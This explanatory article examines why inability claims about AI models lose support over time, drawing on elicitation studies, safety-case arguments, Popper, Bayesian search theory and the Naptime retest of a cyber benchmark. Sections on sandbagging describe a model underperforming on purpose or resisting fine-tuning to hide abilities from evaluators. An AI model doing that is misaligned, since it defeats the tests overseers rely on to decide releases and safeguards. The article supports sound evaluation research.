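# Why claims that an AI model lacks a capability decay faster than demonstrations of capability

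## What does it mean for an AI model to have or lack a capability?

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can or cannot do, such as that it can pass a bar exam or that it cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers check such claims through capability evaluation, which means setting the model tasks and scoring its output. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A genuine success shows that a model can do a task. The only evidence that it can't is failure, and a model may fail because the task is beyond it or because the tester asked badly.

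### The model and the system around it

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. Billions of numbers called weights determine those scores. Developers set the weights by training the model, and they then stay the same until someone trains it again. A fixed model is a trained model whose weights do not change, whatever instructions or tools people give it.

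The function is of little use alone. Other software has to turn text into tokens, choose a next token from the scores and repeat the process, often thousands of times. The company that runs a chatbot usually adds standing instructions and content filters. It may also add a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so it can search or run code, read the result and try again. The model and all of these parts together make up an AI system.

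The boundary between a model and the system around it is partly a matter of choice. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its weights and its architecture (the layout of the function). They count everything else, from the wording of a prompt to the scaffold, as background conditions. They compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The lighting in the room affects how well he does on the day, but it is not part of him. They admit that the boundary is largely a convention, and they would treat a very elaborate scaffold as making a new model.

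The convention matters for old test results. If every new scaffold counted as a new model, a success with better software could never overturn an earlier finding of failure, because the two results would be about different models. Defining the model by its weights also suits questions of safety, because a company may publish the weights or a thief may copy them, and whoever has them can write new software around them.

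### Ability, habit and luck

A capability is a level of performance on a stated kind of task that somebody can get a model to reach within a stated budget. This is different from what the model does by default. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), a study of three language models, gives a small example. In 90 exploratory trials, it asked the models outright for content without ordinary causes, such as supernatural elements, and they supplied it 80 to 87 percent of the time. Standard prompts may not elicit such content, so counting how often it appears in response to them would measure the models' habits rather than their capabilities. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, similarly separates skills from propensities (what a model tends to do), but says that a precise dividing line is hard to give.

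Harding and Sharadin describe what they take to be the working definition among engineers: a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task. Requiring reliability rules out flukes, such as a program that prints random tokens and happens to print a correct answer, but it doesn't rule out success for the wrong reason. If a user tells a chatbot to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the chatbot gives the right number without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin therefore also require that the best explanation of the output be that it is directed at the task. One way to check this is to alter the input. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if the word "plus" replaces the sign. In the strict sense, a demonstration is an observed success that passes checks like this.

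*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires a model's average score over a range of prompts to exceed a baseline, so a skill that only one peculiar prompt unlocks would count as missing. The average is probably the better guide for a customer who types the first thing that comes to mind. It can mislead when the concern is safety, because an attacker can search for the one prompt that works and reuse it.

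### One task, four attempts

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, by prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing or further training. Holiday planning shows how much it can matter. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, took requests from the logs of a travel-planning website and gave language models lists of flights, hotels and attractions from which to build an itinerary. A plan passed their format check if it kept to the required layout, used only items from the lists, got names and times right and did not mix up the descriptions of attractions. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-14B, which anyone can download, on 1,000 test requests:

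| What the researchers did | Plans that passed | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly, with full instructions | 40% | 12 |
| Added "Let's think step by step" and switched on the model's thinking mode | 31% | 18 |
| Put the model in a scaffold with a tool that checks each day's plan | 55% | 26 |
| Trained the model further, by three methods | 83–85% | 13–15 |

A tester who had stopped after the two prompts would have recorded 40 percent and might have written that Qwen3-14B cannot plan trips dependably. The scaffold raised the score by letting the model submit a draft, read the tool's feedback and revise. The model's true capability is at least as high as its best valid score so far. A worse method, such as the step-by-step prompt, does not change this lower bound.

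The last row raises the harder question of whether training reveals a capability or creates one. Qu and colleagues first trained the model on 2,094 acceptable plans written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Two further rounds, one on the model's own best attempts and one that rewarded plans for obeying the rules, each added about two points to that result. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calls all of these methods "post-training enhancements", and distinguishes those that change the weights from those that change how people use the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* gives this distinction more weight, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that rule, Qwen3-14B showed no latent capability to pass four times in five, at least with the prompts and tools in the table.

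Safety testers mostly take the broader view and count a modest amount of training as elicitation, because anyone who has the weights can do the same. Some of the increase from 55 to 83 percent may well come from teaching rather than elicitation, given where the example plans came from, but the figures don't show how much. The training also changed the weights, so results like these should be labeled differently from results obtained without changing them.

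Much of the dispute goes away once the claim specifies an elicitation budget, meaning the tokens, attempts, money, time or skill that a test or a user may use to elicit the capability. The trip-planning scaffold, for example, let the model call the checking tool up to five times and counted any run that exceeded the limit as a failure. A larger budget does not always help. A heavier checking loop took 64 seconds per plan, and only 50 percent of its plans passed.

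Suppose a travel firm will use the model only if 80 percent of its plans pass, which makes 80 percent the threshold. On a budget that allows prompts and tools, the model's best result falls short by 25 points, and that gap is the margin. On a budget that also allows training on two thousand examples, the same model meets the threshold. In safety work, the threshold is the level of performance at which people judge a capability dangerous enough to need new safeguards. An inability claim is the claim that no method within a stated budget, including methods nobody has tried yet, brings the model up to that threshold. Published claims often leave out the budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim that doesn't specify how the capability was elicited is a claim about only one testing configuration.

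### How a safety argument uses failure

Inability claims matter most in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. A safety case has objectives (such as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a disaster), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states the conditions under which the case holds.

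*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, using the example of a diamond and a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, because the robber does not steal, because a credible security chief vouches for it, or because the robber is an infant. The last case illustrates an inability argument, which is that the AI is too weak to cause the harm in question in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The standard form of this argument has six steps.

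1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome.
2. The red team designs stand-in tasks ("proxy tasks"), chosen so that an AI that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The AI fails the stand-in tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has at them.
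5. The AI will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the AI.

In one of their examples, terrorists ask a chatbot for a bioweapon recipe. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the proxy is a set of questions about bioweapon development, and a score above 50 percent is the warning sign.

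Every step after the first can fail in its own way. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that the stand-in works only if success at it is necessary for success at the real thing. If a model could reach the weapon by an unforeseen route that didn't require answering the questions, the argument would fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a similar objection, that tests observe behaviour in specific tasks while the safety claim concerns the absence of dangerous capabilities inside the model.

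The fourth step is open to doubt. Fine-tuning on human examples may miss an ability if the model would do the task in a way the examples do not show, if the examples are too few or too similar, or if the training goes wrong. A sufficiently advanced system might resist the training to hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand well when the method works.

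The fifth step may stop holding over time. A system that keeps learning in use might pick up missing knowledge from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, and if the weights are public, anyone can train the system further. New scaffolds affect the sixth step too, since a red team is unlikely to find the best one for any given task. Clymer and colleagues suggest two remedies. A developer can monitor the system and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, which works only while the weights are secure, or it can demonstrate a large margin of safety by showing that the AI also fails easier versions of the dangerous task. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case that allows for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

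### The thesis, and what "decay" means

Later work on a model seldom overturns a valid demonstration that the model has a capability. A finding that the model lacks a capability covers only the methods the testers tried, and it loses support as people find better ways to use the model.

The writer Gwern stated the core of this thesis in *GPT 3* (2020), after a week of trying out OpenAI's model GPT-3. Gwern argued that sampling a model's output can prove that knowledge is present but not that it is absent, since a failure may be the fault of the prompt. The concern with time comes from the safety-case literature, in the premise that failure must persist through deployment. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, put the thesis most bluntly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (November 2024). They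 write that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper ones, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best a model can give. A failure could become a success with more training, a new scaffold, a new way of interacting with the model, or material in the prompt from which the model learns a component skill it lacked.

Barnett and Thiergart qualify both the claim that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities and the claim that they cannot set an upper bound. Success on test questions shows what the model can do on similar questions, but how far it carries over to real situations is uncertain. The claim about upper bounds needs more qualification. Where the worry is human misuse, testers don't need to find a model's absolute limit. They only need to be better at elicitation than the attackers, which Barnett and Thiergart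 consider possible in principle but beyond current practice. For an AI acting on its own, they don't think this would be enough, because the system might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out. The case against upper bounds is therefore strongest when the bound is meant to hold however much effort goes into elicitation.

Later work has mostly accepted the asymmetry and tried to measure it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi agree that current practice readily shows what a model can do but rarely gives rigorous evidence of what it cannot, and they recast the claim that a capability is absent as a statistical test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that testers can calculate, before they run an evaluation, how much confidence a clean result would justify. It also calls the view that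 safety benchmarks are worthless an overcorrection.

"Decay" here means that a claim about an unchanged model loses support. The weights are the same as on the day of the test, so if a method within the budget reaches the threshold now, it would have done so then. Over time, there is less reason to believe that no such method exists. (If the budget is set in dollars rather than tokens, a method may also come within budget later because the same money buys more computing.) A newer model's success is not evidence about what an older model can do. GPT-5.4 passed the trip-planning check 82 percent of the time on the direct request, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. A travel firm might choose its supplier on that basis, but the evidence that 40 percent was too low for Qwen3-14B came when the same weights reached 55 percent with a checking tool.

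## Why does one success prove more than many failures?

Qwen3-14B passed the trip-planning check on 55 percent of requests once Qu and colleagues gave it a checking tool. That one method was enough to show the model can reach that level. Showing that it cannot reach 80 percent without further training would require ruling out every prompt and tool that fits the budget, and Qu and colleagues tried only a handful. The difference is partly logical and partly due to how much testers know about their own errors.

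### Some method, or no method

The philosopher Karl Popper described the logical part of the answer in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A singular statement reports one observation, such as "this swan is white". A universal statement covers every case of a kind. Universal statements never follow from singular ones, however many there are, but a singular statement can contradict a universal one, as when the sighting of one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

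By contrast, a single example can prove an existential statement, which asserts that at least one thing of a kind exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns. Capturing one would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to see one in a particular place does not show that none lives elsewhere.

A capability claim is existential (some method within the budget brings the model up to the threshold), while an inability claim is universal (every method within the budget leaves the model below it). One method that works therefore proves the capability claim and refutes the inability claim. A method that fails rules out only itself, and there are usually far too many methods to test them all. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, even before counting tools or repeated attempts.

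Testers can prove a universal claim if it covers few enough cases to check them all. For example, "None of the four methods we tried passed more than 55 percent of the time" is as secure as any other record of what happened. Shortening it to "the model can't do better than 55 percent" makes it fragile, because the claim then covers methods the testers didn't try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes this gap as the difference between performance (showing an ability) and competence (having it).

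"One success" means one method that reaches the threshold, and showing that it does may take more than one good output. If the threshold is that 80 percent of plans pass, testers need enough plans to estimate the pass rate. A single working output is enough if the threshold is one success in a thousand attempts, as it might be for an attacker who can check whether malicious code works. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the related point that testers need large samples only to measure average performance. To find the best a system can achieve, a few closely watched runs may work better, because a person can step in to clear obstacles unrelated to the capability, such as a CAPTCHA.

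The logic also assumes that the success was real. Popper (1959) admitted, in a passage reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because someone can always say that the experimental results are unreliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict. The jury follows clear rules and its verdict stands as fact, but a court can still quash it. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that completing a task "conclusively establishes" a capability therefore holds only if the verdict on the task was right. For instance, the model may have seen the answers in training, or the grader may have made a mistake.

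### The best score so far

The same reasoning can be put in terms of scores. Let *s*(*m*) be the average score that a fixed model would get with method *m* over a very long run of tasks. After testers have tried *n* methods, the lower bound on the model's capability is the highest of their scores:

*L*ₙ = max{*s*(*m*₁), *s*(*m*₂), …, *s*(*m*ₙ)}

Trying one more method changes this to *L*ₙ₊₁ = max{*L*ₙ, *s*(*m*ₙ₊₁)}, so the lower bound can never fall. Without further training, the trip-planning methods scored 40, 31, 50 and 55 percent. In that order, they give lower bounds of 40, 40, 50 and 55 percent.

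The true capability, *C*, is the least upper bound of *s*(*m*) over all methods within the budget, tried or not, which is the smallest number that no method's score exceeds. (There may be no maximum, because for every method there could be a slightly better one.) Since the tried methods are among those within the budget, *L*ₙ is never greater than *C*. If *L*ₙ reaches the threshold, *C* does too. If *L*ₙ falls short, *C* may or may not reach it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

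When a lower bound on a model's capability stops rising, the model may have reached its limit, or the testers may have run out of ideas. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes this geometrically. Elicitation enlarges an observed inner region, and the uncertainty is the gap between that region and an outer boundary. Successes don't show where the outer boundary is, so placing it requires further assumptions.

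Test scores are estimates from a limited number of tasks, so taking the best of many scores can set the lower bound too high. Suppose testers try 100 prompts on 20 tasks each, and the model's true success rate is 50 percent with every prompt. The chance that at least one prompt scores 75 percent or better by luck is almost nine in ten. The usual remedy is to rerun the winning prompt on new tasks and count only the second score. The rule that the lower bound never falls strictly applies only to true averages, and a published "best score" can fall on re-testing if the testers picked it from many noisy ones.

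### Hiding an ability is easier than faking one

Sandbagging, when a model underperforms on purpose, is another reason one success proves more than many failures. The usual explanation is that testers may not have tried hard enough. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) instead starts from the evaluator and describes both the evaluator and the model by which inputs each can tell apart.

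In an eye test with two shades of green, somebody who sees the difference can pretend not to, but somebody who doesn't see it cannot keep naming the shades correctly, except by luck. Mahran proves a general result of this kind. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can respond as though it drew fewer, while a model that confuses two inputs the evaluator distinguishes will fail a suitable test once the evaluator has tried both. A model that exactly imitates a weaker one behaves identically to it, so harder questions cannot expose the imitation.

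The result has two limits. Telling inputs apart is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient, and a program that merely copies its input would pass Mahran's central test. The result also shows what a suitably skilled model could do, not what any particular model does. Still, it means that even a very long run of failures can't rule out a capability on behavioural evidence alone unless the tester assumes that the model was cooperating.

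### Weaker evidence and wider claims

A claim that a model can't do something can lose its support even though its meaning stays the same. Suppose someone claims in 2024 that a model can't do a task with any prompt of up to 2,000 tokens in ten attempts. The claim covers the same methods in 2026, so if someone then finds such a prompt that works, the claim was false all along.

A claim can also come to cover more while its wording stays the same. Suppose someone claims that no attacker with $1,000 can get a model to write a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw, and the cheapest method uses a billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that method costs $10,000, so the claim is true. If the price falls to $1 per million, the method costs $1,000 and the claim becomes false. It was correct when it was made, but it now covers a method the attacker couldn't afford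 before.

New software can make a true claim false or show that it was false from the start, depending on how the claim states its budget. Suppose someone publishes a scaffold that lets an old model complete an attack it had always failed. If the budget allowed for a month of a competent engineer's work, the engineer could have written that scaffold at the time of the test, so the claim was never true. If the budget covered only people who cannot program and who use publicly available tools, the claim may well have been true until the scaffold came out. Theft of a model's weights expands what a claim about attackers must cover much more abruptly than new software does. Barnett and Thiergart point out that theft puts attackers on essentially the same footing as the evaluators, who may have relied on being the only ones able to train the model further.

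Widening can undermine only claims of inability, because adding methods to the budget can raise *C* but never lower it. If prices fall, a demonstration that an attacker with $1,000 can do something still holds, but a claim that the attacker can't do it may become false. A developer can guard against widening by stating the budget in fixed quantities, such as tokens, or by giving the claim an expiry date, but neither step helps if the original search was poor.

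### What a failed search is worth

Popper held that surviving tests never makes a universal claim even probable, because assigning it a probability would require a principle of induction, which would itself need justifying. That position is hard to use when deciding whether to release a model. Most people would give more weight to a failed search by fifty experts than to one by an unmotivated intern, and probability theory can express how much more.

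Cook (2011) argues in a blog post that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" confuses evidence with proof. Nobody has seen a dodo in three centuries, which is very good evidence that dodos are extinct. But such evidence can mislead. Scientists believed that the coelacanth, a fish then known only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

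The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the saying in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His central example is the search for fossils of intermediate forms as evidence about whether two species share an ancestor. What a search result implies depends on how probable that result would be under each hypothesis. If finding a fossil would count in favour of shared ancestry, then not finding one must count against it, though perhaps only slightly, since fossils are rare and a search could easily miss them even if the ancestor existed.

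Two error rates determine how strong the evidence from testing a model is. The miss rate is the chance that a test fails to find a capability the model has, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it reports one the model lacks. Suppose a test has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the testers think beforehand that a model has a 30 percent chance of having some capability. Among 1,000 such models, they would expect 300 to have the capability and 700 to lack it.

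The search will find the capability in 270 of the 300 models that have it and miss it in 30. It will correctly find nothing in 693 of the other 700 and falsely report the capability in 7. Of the 723 failed searches, 30 involve a capable model, so a failed search lowers the probability that a model has the capability from 30 percent to about 4 percent. Of the 277 reported successes, 270 are real, so a success raises the probability to about 97.5 percent.

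Now suppose that the testers learn something new about their test after they have run it.

| Error rates | Probability of the capability after a failed search | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|
| As first believed (miss rate 10%, false-alarm rate 1%) | 4% | 97.5% |
| The miss rate was really 60% | 21% | 94.5% |
| The false-alarm rate was really 30% (miss rate still 10%) | 6% | 56% |

If the true miss rate was 60 percent, the tests would have missed 180 of the 300 capable models. The probability that a model is capable despite a failed search would then be five times what the testers thought, while a reported success would be almost as reliable as before. Underestimating the false-alarm rate has the opposite effect. If the testers were right about the miss rate but there were 210 false alarms beside the 270 real successes, a reported success would be correct only about 56 percent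 of the time.

The general rule is easiest to state using the odds, which are the probability that the model has the capability divided by the probability that it doesn't. A failure multiplies the odds by the miss rate divided by (1 − the false-alarm rate). A success multiplies them by (1 − the miss rate) divided by the false-alarm rate. With the original figures, a failure divides the odds by about 10 and a success multiplies them by 90.

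Underestimating the false-alarm rate would also weaken the conclusion drawn from a success. If that rate had turned out to be six times as high as believed, as the miss rate did, the probability after a success would have dropped from 97.5 to 86.5 percent. The asymmetry comes from what testers can find out. They can examine a success by reading the output, repeating the run or altering the input, and each of these checks lowers the false-alarm rate. The miss rate depends on how the model would have responded to methods that nobody used, perhaps because nobody had thought of them, so it is harder to estimate and more likely to need correcting later.

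Discrediting a failed search can at most cancel its effect on the estimate. If the search would have come up empty 99 percent of the time whether or not the model had the capability, it carried no information, and the probability that the model has the capability goes back to the original 30 percent. Raising it further would take positive evidence of the capability.

### Old evidence and new information

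The date of the test does not appear in these formulas. A failed search from two years ago is as strong a piece of evidence as it was then, unless someone has since learned more about its miss rate. Age matters in practice because two years is long enough for people to publish better prompts and tools, and to discover what the old ones missed.

The search for Air France Flight 447 is a well-documented case outside AI. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Crews on two ships listened for the flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. In July 2010, French investigators asked a team of search analysts to map where the wreck was likely to be, taking the failed searches into account.

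Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they updated their map of the wreckage's likely location after ships failed to hear the aircraft's beacons. They estimated that the sensors had a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon within about 1.7 kilometres, and that each beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash. After accounting for the chance that both beacons broke together, they put the probability of detection at 77 percent, which left a 23 percent chance of a miss. They therefore multiplied the probability of every spot within range of the ships' paths by 0.23, then rescaled the map. Because they had doubts about the beacons, they also drew a second map that assumed neither had worked.

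In April 2011, after a week of looking, searchers found the wreck in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. It lay in a high-probability region of the second map. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) remarks that the team would not have found the plane if they had assumed the area was empty because it had been searched.

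The beacon search had always been weak evidence because it depended on broken equipment, and the passing of two years had not made it weaker. The analysts could give it the right weight only by questioning its miss rate. They had better reason to trust the sonar search of August 2009, to which they gave a 90 percent chance of detection within the area it covered. The sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, so they knew it was working.

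Stone and colleagues write that it would have been better to include the doubt about the beacons in a single calculation. Testers of AI models can do the same when they are unsure of their miss rate. If there is an 80 percent chance that the rate is 10 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 60 percent, the average is 20 percent. After a failed search, the probability that the model has the capability is then about 8 percent, rather than the 4 percent that the more optimistic rate would give.

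A tester who expects future evidence, on balance, to raise the probability of a capability should raise it today. If testers did this perfectly, their stated probabilities would not rise on average. Most searches would find nothing and lower the probability a little, and an occasional success would raise it close to certainty. Inability claims therefore lose support systematically only if testers start out too confident in their searches. Re-testing unchanged models can show whether they do.

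### Why many failures may count as one

Ten failed searches are far better evidence than one if the searches miss things independently. With a 10 percent miss rate, ten failures in a row would bring the probability in the example below one in a billion.

But searches by the same team with similar tools probably share blind spots. Suppose half of the 10 percent miss rate comes from a blind spot common to all ten searches, and half from bad luck that varies between searches. Repeating the search makes up for bad luck but not for the blind spot. After ten failures, the probability that the model has the capability is still about 2.3 percent, not much below the 4 percent after one. If the capability needs a tool that nobody on the team has thought to build, the tenth search is no more likely to find it than the first.

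*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts a hundred prompts from one expert as only one trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the model's last reply. A second independent trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. According to the paper, counting the prompts separately is the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence. Even this rule may be too generous, because two operators can start afresh and still share the same assumptions about how to use a model.

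### Zero successes in *n* attempts

Repetition is more informative when the question is how often one particular method works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is below 5 percent when *p* is above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see no successes in *n* attempts can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below about 3/*n*.

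Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, traces it to papers from 1981 and 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their new keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for *n* above 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death may still have a death rate of up to 3 percent.

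The same calculation applies to a set of test prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The true rate could still be one in a thousand, in which case 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers 59 percent of the time.

The bound is looser if the prompts resemble one another, as they often do when testers produce them from templates. If the prompts come in families of 25 and answers within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 2 percent.

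A low success rate per attempt may also not be reassuring if users can try many times. After 300 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that a user's chance of succeeding at least once is below 5 percent, testers would need to see nearly 60 failures for every attempt the user can make.

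The more serious limitation is that the rule applies only to the method tested. Three hundred failures without a code-running tool put no bound on the success rate with one, or on the rate for prompts from a different source. All the harmful behaviour could occur on a type of request that the test never included but that makes up most of what attackers send. In terms of the lower bound, 300 failures give quite a good estimate of one *s*(*m*) but don't narrow the possible values of *C*.

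### When a clean result is the stronger evidence

Many failures can be stronger evidence than one success when the claim is about a frequency. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers whether a model gives harmful answers 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time. If none of 520 prompts draws a harmful answer, the result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If one does, the result still favours the lower rate, but only by about 7 to 1, because a 1 percent rate would produce about five harmful answers on average.

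When harms are rarer, one harmful answer is again stronger evidence than a clean result, but neither is convincing. If the harm rate is either 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent, a clean result favours the lower rate by 1.3 to 1, and one harmful answer favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

The result is very different when the question is whether any method can make the model produce the output. If a procedure gives false positives 1 percent of the time, a reproduced success favours capability by about 100 to 1. A test with no successes barely changes the odds, however many prompts it covers, when even a capable model would rarely succeed. This asymmetry therefore applies to claims about what is possible, not to claims about what usually happens. A company that wants to know how often its customers will see a bad answer can learn a great deal from a large test that finds none.

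### Universal claims in positive words

Claims that an AI model lacks a capability tend to contain words like "cannot" or "no", but rewording them positively would not make them harder to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "All As are X" means the same as "No A is not-X". Physicists can state the conservation of energy as a law about all processes or as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, and one working machine would refute either version.

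| Claim | Type | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt gets the model to write a working exploit | Existential, worded positively | Discovering that the observed success was not genuine |
| The model does not always refuse to write exploits | Existential, worded negatively | Discovering that the observed lapse was not genuine |
| No prompt gets the model to write a working exploit | Universal, worded negatively | One prompt that does |
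| The model refuses every request to write an exploit | Universal, worded positively | One request that it carries out |

Many claims about ability are partly universal. Saying that a model dependably answers tax questions means that some way of using it works on nearly all tax questions. Testing shows that this way of using it exists and works on the questions asked, but "nearly all" is inferred from that sample. A claim that the model gets every tax question right is about as fragile as a claim that it can't help a hacker, because a single wrong answer would disprove it.

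Safety work can't avoid universal claims, because preventing a harm means closing every route to it. Popper thought such claims were worth making because they risk being refuted, and wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". Developers who stop arguing that a model is too weak to cause harm often argue instead that its safeguards will stop anyone from misusing it. This is also a universal claim, because it covers every attack within some budget, and testers who fail to break the safeguards may also have missed an attack that works.

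## How much more have unchanged models been found to do after a first test?

Since 2024, several retests have found much more capability than the first tests did, using the same model weights but changing the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or the grading. Some scores rose from near zero to near the top of the scale. Retests would seldom find much more if testers accurately judged how much capability their first tests missed.

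### Project Naptime

In April 2024, Meta released *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. Part of it checks whether a model can exploit flaws in software. A generator writes small flawed programs at random, so no model can have memorised the answers. In the buffer-overflow tests, a program copies the user's input into a block of memory, and input too long for the block overwrites whatever lies next to it. The model reads the source code and has to supply an input that changes a particular number stored next to the block. It earns half a point for changing the number and a full point for setting it to a value in a given range.

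GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, averaged 0.05. No other model did well either, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in this field. They expected scores to rise as models got better at coding.

About two months later, in June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in software, put the same GPT-4 Turbo in a scaffold called Naptime. The model scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 with several.

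They thought the original prompt made the task unrealistically hard. It gave the model a whole source file and accepted only the final input as a reply, with no reasoning. People who do this work form a guess, try it and revise. Naptime lets the model write out its reasoning and gives it tools to browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. When the model reports success, a separate checker confirms it. The model gets several independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

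Before trying any of this, Glazunov and Brand ran the original prompt again. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on buffer overflows, close to the published 0.05. On a second set of tests, in which the model tries to crash a program by corrupting its memory, it matched its published score of 0.16. The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo's scores changed with the method. The memory-corruption column uses a corrected version of those tests.

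| Method | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Original prompt with better crash detection, one attempt | not applicable | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 (with better crash detection) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Trying the original prompt 20 times raised the buffer-overflow score only to 0.20, and every success scored half a point. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.5 with further attempts. Because the original prompt forbade reasoning, all 20 attempts had the same limitation, and a single attempt that allowed reasoning scored far higher.

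Barnett and Thiergart, who use Naptime as their main example of poor elicitation, write that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the flaws. Even that figure is probably too high because of the half points. The original prompt never produced a complete exploit in the repeat runs, so the model arguably went from exploiting none of the flaws to exploiting all of them.

The reported rise in memory corruption scores from 0.24 to 0.76 overstates GPT-4 Turbo's improvement. The 0.24 was Mistral Small's score, the best of any model in the original tests, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16. The 0.76 was too high because some of the generated programs crashed at any unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the planted flaw. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.12 to 0.55. About a third of this gain came from AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes memory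 errors easier to detect. Adding it without changing the prompt raised the score to 0.26, so some of the original failures were probably successes that the grader didn't register.

The gains also differed between models. On buffer overflows, with 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.02 under the original prompt to 0.99 with Naptime, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand suspected that smaller models struggle to chain so many tool calls. But adding one sentence that told the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it raised the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 with Naptime to as much as 0.72. They expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too. Low scores with Naptime were therefore weak evidence of inability, even though its designers had set out to fix this problem.

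Naptime refuted the claim that these models were far from doing well on the benchmark, but it was much weaker evidence against the claim about real attacks. Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to security researchers' daily work. Every exercise contains a flaw, and the model always reaches it the same way, whereas much of a researcher's job is working out where to look.

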